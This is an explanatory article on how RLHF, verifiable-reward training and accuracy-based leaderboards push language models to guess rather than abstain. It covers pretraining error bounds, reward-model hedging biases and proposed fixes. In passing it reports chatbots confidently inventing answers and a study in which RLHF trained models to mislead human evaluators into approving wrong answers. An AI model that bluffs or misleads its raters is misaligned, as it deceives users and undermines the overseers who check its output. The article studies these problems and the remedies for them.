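# Can RLHF Stop Language Models from Guessing, and Why Do Most Evaluations Still Reward Answers?

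## Guessing, abstaining and how RLHF works

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to look things up, and the models often give specific answers to questions they cannot determine the answer to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

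The same researchers later asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for and reproduced the replies in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund traded in New York, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it didn't know.

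Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way for developers to change how a model responds. It trains the model to produce responses that people prefer. Whether it can stop a model from guessing depends on what people prefer, the model's other training, and how developers judge which model is better.

### What counts as a guess

Here, guessing means giving a specific answer when the model is unlikely to be right. Abstaining means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". Refusing a harmful request doesn't count as abstaining, though the wording can be similar.

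Many researchers use "hallucination" for any factual error, but Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want to reserve it for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without suitable qualification. The two definitions differ on hedged answers, such as "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure". If the year is wrong, that reply is a hallucination on the broad definition and an honest hypothesis on the narrow one. It is not an abstention, because it still gives the user an answer. Hedging every answer is unhelpful, because users can no longer tell which answers to doubt.

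Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Abstaining well takes discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones case by case, and a calibrated model can lack it. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 40%.

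### Training, step by step

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters to give high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody labels the statements in the text true or false. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a regularly updated textbook, shows the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then drifting to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. The model is continuing a document, and it gives an answer only because documents of that sort tend to contain one.

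Guessing starts in pretraining. Spelling errors disappear with enough data because spelling follows patterns, but a model has no pattern from which to infer a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a stylised version of the problem, that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The bound applies to calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce. Later stages can still remove the errors, since a model that abstains on those birthdays makes no mistake.

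The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gathers prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses, using the same next-token objective as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that set the pattern for later work, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. More recent open recipes use around a million examples, most of them machine-written. Imitation can encourage guessing because whoever writes the responses may know things that the model does not. Training on a confident statement of such a fact teaches the model to sound like an expert on something it doesn't know.

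RLHF collects human judgements as comparisons between responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the signal is noisy. When the criteria conflicted, the team put helpfulness first in the training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. They were thinking of harmful requests rather than unanswerable questions, but a wrong answer can easily look more helpful than no answer.

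The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns two scores into a probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Each response has a strength, the exponential of its score, and its chance of being preferred is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

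The formula contains no term for truth. It also doesn't give "I don't know" a fixed value, because only differences between scores count, and adding five points to every response's score would change nothing. The score of an abstention relative to other responses depends on the contractors' comparisons. If they usually pick a fluent wrong answer over an admission of ignorance, a reward model that correctly learns their preferences will score the wrong answer higher.

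In the last step the model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the parameters towards higher scores. The quantity it maximises is

average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets the price of moving. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that chases a proxy too hard finds its flaws.

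The penalty also keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, including its tendency to answer, so even a reward that clearly favours abstention may produce little of it. At the optimum of this objective, the odds between two responses equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). Suppose a model initially abstains on a question 1% of the time, and the reward model scores abstaining two points above answering. With β = 1, training to the optimum raises abstention to only about 7%. With β = 0.5, it reaches about 36%.

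Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, making the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Strong language models, rather than people, now judge most of the response pairs in popular DPO datasets.

### When a checker replaces the human judge

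Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use human preferences. The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each attempt with a known correct answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Lambert's team coined the name in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made the method famous soon after. RLVR is now the main way to train models that reason at length before answering. Many RLVR training runs omit the KL penalty because a check against a known answer is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

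RLHF and RLVR treat guessing very differently. Under RLHF, an abstention gets whatever score people's choices imply. Under the usual form of RLVR, a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, so an abstention scores the same as a wrong answer. The choice of training questions also favors guessing. Lambert explains that a model learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right, so many developers keep only those it solves between 20% and 80% of the time. On these questions, an attempt has a decent chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none. This selection also removes the questions the model has little hope of solving, where "I don't know" would be the right response.

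But a developer writes the RLVR rule explicitly and can change it, for instance by subtracting points for wrong answers (how many points is a theoretical question). Changing what many contractors prefer is harder. It is therefore useful to distinguish RLHF in the strict sense, where the reward is learned from human preferences, from reinforcement learning in general.

In released models, the effects of RLHF are seldom easy to separate from those of other training. The last stage of DeepSeek R1's training mixed verifiable rewards with reward models for general preferences. In some of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train ten or more specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one. If the final model guesses less than its predecessor, we can't attribute the change to RLHF without comparing versions from before and after the RLHF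 stage.

### One test, two models

How much a model guesses also depends on what one counts. For example, two models with identical knowledge might take a test of 100 factual questions. Each is certain to be right on 40 and has a one-in-ten chance on each of the other 60. The cautious model answers the 40 and abstains on the rest. The guessing model answers everything and gets six of the 60 right by luck.

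| Measure | Calculation | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 40% | 46% |
| Error rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 0% | 54% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 60% | 0% |
| Attempted accuracy | correct ÷ questions answered | 100% | 46% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ all responses that were not correct | 0% | 100% |
| Net score | % correct − % wrong | +40 | −8 |

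The guessing model scores six points higher on accuracy but 48 points lower on net score. Accuracy is the result of binary grading, which gives one point for a correct response and zero for everything else, so a guess can only help. The same reversal occurs outside invented examples. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the company's o4-mini model narrowly beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy while making almost three times as many errors.

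The table's definitions of hallucination rate and net score come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its grading has a fourth category, partial answers, which are right but not precise enough. These count among the responses that were not correct, and neither add to the net score nor subtract from it. The grader records a question as not attempted only when the model gives no answer, so a hedged guess is graded like any other answer.

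Neither measure is safe to read alone. Hallucination rate describes what a model does when it fails to answer correctly, but not how often it fails. For example, a model with 95 correct answers and five wrong ones has a hallucination rate of 100% and an error rate of 5%. Net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so a guess is worthwhile only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, and not every use of a model calls for that standard. Net score can also favor abstaining. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, ahead of the guessing model in the table, and Jackson and colleagues calculate that it would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested.

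The cautious model in the table is also better than any real one, since it identifies exactly which 60 questions to skip. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has typical discrimination, meaning that it assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one about 71% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5%, the model also has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Keeping more of those correct answers means accepting some guesses, so a developer who leaves a model a little too willing to answer may have reasons other than its leaderboard score.

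Leaderboards can encourage guessing indirectly, even if benchmark scores are never used as training rewards. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but as Kalai and colleagues describe, developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by how the resulting models score. When the score is accuracy, a change that turns guesses into abstentions lowers it, so a laboratory that went by the first row of the table would keep the guessing model.

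Two questions remain, and they need different kinds of evidence. Can developers make the training reward favour abstention when a model does not know the answer? And does the way they score and select models discourage abstention?

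## Theory: which reward makes a model abstain

A reward favours abstention on a question when answering earns less, on average, than abstaining. This condition determines how large the penalty for a wrong answer must be. The required penalty changes if the judge misses some errors, or if training has to overcome a model's habit of answering. The errors that the reward has to correct arise earlier, during pretraining.

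### The errors that pretraining leaves

Kalai and colleagues show that a language model fitted to its training corpus in the usual way should make mistakes, even if the corpus contains only true statements. They show this by comparing writing with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. The result can't apply to every language model, because a model that recited the true corpus word for word, or answered "I don't know" to everything, would never be wrong.

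Half the items in the judging test come from the corpus, so they are valid. The other half are errors, picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |E| plausible errors, a text counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as "error" otherwise. The result is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

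where |V| is the number of valid texts and δ measures miscalibration. For facts such as birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The factor of two follows from the two ways a model can fail a test item. If it gives an error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, it fails an item that makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and it writes that error at least twice as often as that share. If it gives a valid text too little probability, the missing probability must go to other texts. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the cut-off as the corpus does, and the few valid texts there can account for little of it, so most goes to errors.

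A model with no information about a person's birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error and gets the valid half of the test wrong. The bound on its error rate is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

Kalai and colleagues get a figure for a whole corpus from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. When someone draws items at random, the share of draws that produced an item seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. The number of facts that appear only once in a corpus therefore indicates how many facts it lacks. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, this implies that the model will make errors on at least about 20%. These unavoidable errors fall on birthdays the model never saw, so it may still be right about those it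 saw once.

The full bound holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are facts seen exactly once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With s at 20%, perfect calibration and 100 million examples, the guaranteed error rate for birthdays is about 18%. With one million examples it is only about 8%, so the 20% figure is approximately right only for very large corpora.

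Adding "I don't know" to the corpus doesn't remove the problem. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorises every fact in the corpus. On every other question, it abstains with the same probability as the corpus distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random, so its abstention rate reflects what other people didn't know.

Some errors have a different cause. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear many times in a corpus. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

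The argument assumes that the model is calibrated in a fairly weak sense, meaning that δ is small. δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the corpus assign to texts above the cut-off. Pretraining should remove most of this difference, because if the totals differ, scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would lower the pretraining loss. That reason doesn't apply to later training, so the theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable after RLHF. A model can avoid these errors, but it must then have a large δ. OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

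Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small models. They first trained simple models that choose each word based on the one before it, using 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, false statements rose from about zero to about 50% of what the models wrote. False statements rose less than the share of facts that appeared once, but miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

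They then fine-tuned four older neural language models on invented biographies. Late in the training of one, T5-small, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times to make the model overconfident about those facts, and hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition cut them by 8–10%.

These results support the theory's account of where errors come from, though Miao and Kearns used the theory as a qualitative guide and did not check the inequality. (The journal's two reviewers were Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the original theorem.) The experiments are less relevant to abstaining, because Miao and Kearns counted hallucinations in text that the models wrote freely. A model could therefore improve by keeping to facts it knew well, which it can't do when it has to answer a user's question.

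### Why binary grading never favours abstaining

Later training that uses binary grading does not reward a model for replacing the birthday errors with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues call this Observation 1 and give a short proof.

Suppose a question has n possible answers, at least one of them correct. The probabilities the model assigns to each answer being correct must then add up to at least 1. So even if the model has no information about which answer is correct, at least one has a probability of 1/n or more. Giving that answer earns at least 1/n points on average, while abstaining earns zero.

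Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. Web search may improve the model's chances, but when the search fails, guessing still scores better than abstaining. The proof assumes that a correct answer exists and that abstentions score zero, so it doesn't apply to a test that includes impossible questions and gives a point for recognising them.

Standard RLVR uses the same scores, so Observation 1 covers it too. The observation doesn't cover RLHF, because human raters can prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

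### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A grader can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error.

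| Penalty L | Threshold t | Equivalent credit for abstaining | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 | −3.0 |

(The OpenAI preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, which is a misprint.)

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described this rule for pattern recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state it in terms of penalties. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. In the scheme above, abstaining earns 1 point less than a correct answer, and an error earns 1 + L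 points less. Dividing both by 1 + L makes the error penalty 1 and gives c = 1/(1 + L), so the threshold is again L/(1 + L).

Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the system doesn't need to know p exactly. When the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. A model could therefore learn to abstain correctly at one fixed penalty without being well calibrated in general.

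The model does need to estimate correctly whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best policy when the probability estimates contain errors. For example, an overconfident model might estimate its chance of being right at 80% when it is really 50%. With L = 3, it would answer and lose an average of one point per question.

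The formula also doesn't determine which L a developer should choose. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. A tester can state the penalty in the question and let the model adjust, but a penalty used only in training has to serve for all kinds of questions, whatever their stakes.

### When raters miss errors

A program with an answer key catches nearly every wrong answer to a simple question, while people miss more of them. The following calculation illustrates how much this difference could matter, but it is not a model fitted to data.

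Suppose a rater notices a wrong answer with probability d and takes off L points. If the rater doesn't notice, the wrong answer earns full credit, just as a correct one would. An abstention still earns zero. The average reward for answering is then

p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − dL] = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + L)

This is positive when

p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + L))

If the right-hand side is negative, the threshold is zero and answering always pays. With d = 1 the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

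With a penalty of L = 3, the threshold is 0.75 if raters catch every error, 0.5 if they catch half, and zero if they catch a quarter, which is no better than binary grading. When raters catch half the errors, the developer would have to raise the penalty to 7 to restore the threshold of 0.75.

Raters in RLHF choose between responses rather than subtracting points for errors. Suppose they prefer a correct answer to an abstention 73% of the time, which the Bradley-Terry model represents as a one-point difference in reward. For the error penalty L to be 3, they would have to prefer an abstention to an error they had spotted 95% of the time.

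If raters spot only half the errors and treat the rest as correct, they will prefer an abstention to a wrong answer about 61% of the time. A reward model that is trained on those choices and can't distinguish the errors raters spotted from the ones they missed will score a wrong answer only about 0.45 points below an abstention. The threshold then falls to about 31%, so the formula, which averages points, may understate how far missed errors lower it.

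There is good reason to think d is often well below 1. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Short factual questions may be easier to check than summaries, especially if the developer gives raters sources.

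Training may also reduce d. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers to questions before RLHF and 58.5% after. Those figures include correct answers that evaluators rejected, so they don't measure d directly, but evaluators also approved wrong answers more often after training.

At the extreme, the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened, and shows that RLHF learns the same reward for outcomes that look identical to them. In the formula this is d = 0, where no penalty is large enough to help. Whether the model abstains then depends on whether raters prefer confident answers to admissions of ignorance. The calculation above leaves out this preference by fixing the abstention's score at zero, but audits of preference data measure it.

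### Why training may correct the habit only in part

Even when the reward is right, the KL penalty limits the change in odds between two responses to a factor of exp(reward gap / β). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) has this problem because it adds a special abstention token that the starting model never uses. The KL penalty for that token is undefined, so the method leaves the token out of the penalty.

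Applying the formula to each possible answer separately would shift probability to the correct one, because that answer earns the reward. This can happen on training questions, where the model can learn the answer, but on a new question the model can't foresee which answer is correct. The illustration that follows therefore treats "answer" as a single action that earns the average reward, p − (1 − p)L.

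Suppose the starting model answers 95% of the time, which is odds of 19:1. It has a 30% chance of being right, and L = 1, so answering earns −0.4 on average. By the threshold rule it should always abstain. After training to the optimum, its odds of answering are

19 × exp(−0.4 / β)

With β = 0.1 the odds fall to about 0.35:1, so the model answers about 26% of the time. With β = 0.4 they fall only to 7:1, so it still answers about 87% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other chances of being right.

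| Chance of being right | Threshold rule | Answering rate, β = 0.1 | Answering rate, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | abstain | 0.1% | 61% |
| 30% | abstain | 26% | 87% |
| 50% | either | 95% | 95% |
| 70% | answer | 99.9% | 98% |

At β = 0.4, the model still answers 61% of the questions it has no chance of getting right. Raising the penalty L to about 2.7 would lower the answering rate in the 30% row to 26%, but it would also raise the threshold from 50% to 73%, which would discourage answers that are more likely right than wrong.

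Multiplying every reward by four is the better remedy. It has the same effect as cutting β from 0.4 to 0.1 and leaves the threshold unchanged. For the same reason, a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer and a credit of 0.75 for abstaining are equivalent for someone sitting an exam but not for a model in training. The rewards in the penalty scheme are four times as far apart, so they shift the model's log odds four times as much.

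The calculation also shows that binary rewards discourage abstention much more when the model has a fair chance of being right than when it has almost none. Under binary grading, answering earns p more than abstaining. Suppose a model initially abstains half the time and β is 0.1. If it has a 30% chance of being right, training raises its answering rate from 50% to about 95%. If it is guessing a birthday with no information, the rate rises only to 50.7%. In principle, binary rewards could therefore leave abstention almost unchanged on questions the model has little chance of getting right. This assumes that the model distinguishes the two kinds of question, but a habit of answering learned on one may well carry over to the other.

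*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that RLHF and RLVR have the same optimum because they differ only in the source of the reward. But developers' algorithms only approximate this objective. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. A run with no KL penalty can therefore also leave a partial correction if it stops early.

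Training can also make a model abstain too much. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines how the model changes during training instead of where it ends up. When a model answers nearly everything and loses points by doing so, training pushes it towards abstaining on everything. As it approaches that point, both the reward signal and the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model weaken. The formula predicts that the model will still answer some of the time, but an actual run could get stuck abstaining on everything.

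All of these calculations assume values for the penalty, the raters' vigilance and the strength of the KL penalty. They can't show that real raters punish the errors they notice, or that a training run ends near its optimum. Observation 1 proves that guessing raises a model's expected accuracy, but not that laboratories choose their models by accuracy. There is direct evidence about the raters, at least, in the comparisons that developers have collected from them.

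## Audits of preference data and reward models

The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF show a mild preference against hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched the four datasets behind a public reward model for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain". Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose plain text about 9% more often than text of either kind. (One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not every choice was a person's.)

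Models also usually state their guesses plainly, with neither hedging nor emphasis. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities, each with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the AI's answer or look it up. They chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

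The counts don't prove that annotators dislike hedging itself, since hedged answers may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time and answers with strengtheners 53%. Annotators who cared only about correctness would therefore also choose fewer hedged answers. Isolating the effect of wording requires comparing hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer.

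### The same answer with different confidence

Zhou and colleagues tested the reward model trained on those four datasets with questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" and replies such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and those expressing uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.9 points between plain and hedged openings implies that people would prefer the plain one more than 99% of the time. The annotators' actual tendency was far weaker. But the replies stopped before naming a city, so these scores may not carry over to complete answers.

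In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and added a numerical confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to each complete response. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. They then tested a reward model and a DPO-trained language model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO defines a reward implicitly.

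When two copies of the same response differed only in the confidence line, both models usually scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one. When Leng and colleagues attached high confidence to the rejected response and low confidence to the chosen one, both models scored the rejected response above the chosen one much more often than without the confidence lines.

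The bias persists in recent reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader of the RewardBench2 leaderboard and the older model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. They used questions from four benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". A sensible reward model would rank the possible responses in this order:

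direct correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ direct wrong

All five models reversed the last two places in this order, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones overall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

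The models also scored a correct answer above a direct wrong one less often when the correct answer was hedged, with an average drop of 22.6 percentage points. On MMLU, the top model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 46% of the time.

The top reward model penalised hedging almost as often when it failed to identify the right answer as when it succeeded. It scored the direct version of a correct MMLU answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it hadn't. A preference for directness would be reasonable if it appeared only when the model had identified the right answer.

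### Removing the bias

Leng and colleagues propose two fixes for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. One changes the reward model, and the other how training uses its scores.

PPO-M, the change to the reward model, starts from ordinary preference pairs. Leng and colleagues add an instruction asking for a confidence score to each prompt and make high-confidence and low-confidence copies of both responses. They then fine-tune an existing reward model to minimise

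−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward and σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term raises the reward for confidence in a chosen response, and the second raises the reward for doubt in a rejected one. PPO then runs as usual with the new reward model.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. During training, it deletes the confidence statement from a response, obtains the score r for what remains, and compares r with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The reward used for training is

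r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a response scores one point above average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points and stating 20% subtracts 0.6. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse, so doubt earns a bonus.

The table gives results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, when the model answered without reasoning first. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

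| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 20.8% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 17.3% | 0.58 |
| Ordinary PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5% | 22.2% | 0.51 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6% | 0.58 |

Both repairs cut calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy, and scores on general conversation benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But neither improved discrimination here over the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. A model with these confidence scores would have an average confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but would be hardly better at choosing which questions to skip. Applying the PPO-M idea to DPO improved both measures. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, calibration error for Mistral-7B fell from 29% to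 10% and discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.62.

Neither repair, PPO-M or PPO-C, uses an answer key. PPO-M treats the chosen response as deserving confidence, and PPO-C does the same for a response with an above-average reward. If annotators chose a persuasive error, PPO-M would train the reward model to favour high confidence in that error.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They collect the model's final internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, for hedged and direct versions of the same answers. Subtracting the average for direct answers from the average for hedged ones gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. For each new response, they remove the part of the activation h that lies along this direction,

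h − (p · h)p

and compute the reward from what is left. Here p has length one, and p · h measures how far the activation points towards hedging.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, before → after (points) | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer on MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the older model) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 38% → 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 3% → 83% |
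| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6% → 70% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28% → 80% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B (the top model) | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2% → 47% |

The correction removed almost all of the penalty on hedged correct answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected rewards also depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, the top model now scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version 65% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 34% when it hadn't.

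The method worked less well on explicit labels of low, medium and high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and the correctness of its choice from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for high confidence evidently carried some useful information, which the correction also removed.

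### Where hedging earns a higher score

Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, found the opposite bias, toward hedging, in models that answer questions about images. They examined VLFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4V, rather than people, rated the responses. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794). "Appears to be" and its variants were 1.85 times as common in the preferred responses.

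Liang and colleagues also edited 96 responses from one model while keeping the responses' claims about the images the same. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be", added an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and appended a sentence of filler. Three newer AI judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the edited versions 0.17 to 0.20 points higher on average. Because the edits were made together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase was due to hedging.

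These results may differ from those for text because the hedges are of a different kind. "I'm not entirely sure" admits the speaker's doubt, while "there appears to be a dog" can sound like careful observation. The task may also matter, because a hedge on a factual question casts doubt on the whole answer, whereas an image description makes many claims and can hedge a few of them while remaining useful. A judge looking for invented objects may also be less likely to mark a claim as false when it is hedged with "appears to be".

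The 1.48 ratio may also partly reflect differences in quality, since the responses in VLFeedback come from 12 models and the better ones may hedge more. The editing experiment avoids this problem, but it used AI judges. Neither result shows that human raters would reward hedged image descriptions, and Liang and colleagues don't compare their findings with the text audits. A direct test would add both kinds of hedge to the same answers and have people and AI judges rate them.

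### From hedging to abstaining

Every response in the tests by Leng and Fein included an answer, so we can't infer from the penalty on hedging how an abstention would score. It might score lower than a hedged guess because it gives the user no answer, or higher than a wrong guess because it contains no error.

There are some reasons to expect raters to mark down abstentions. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw a hedged opening usually chose to look the answer up, as they would have to after an abstention. Raters who judge a reply by whether it saves them work would give both hedged answers and abstentions low scores. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a study of whether preference scores capture what matters in a response, lists refusal to answer among the factors that users care about and draws its error types from those factors. Raters who treat every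 refusal as an error may penalise "I don't know" even when it is the best available response.

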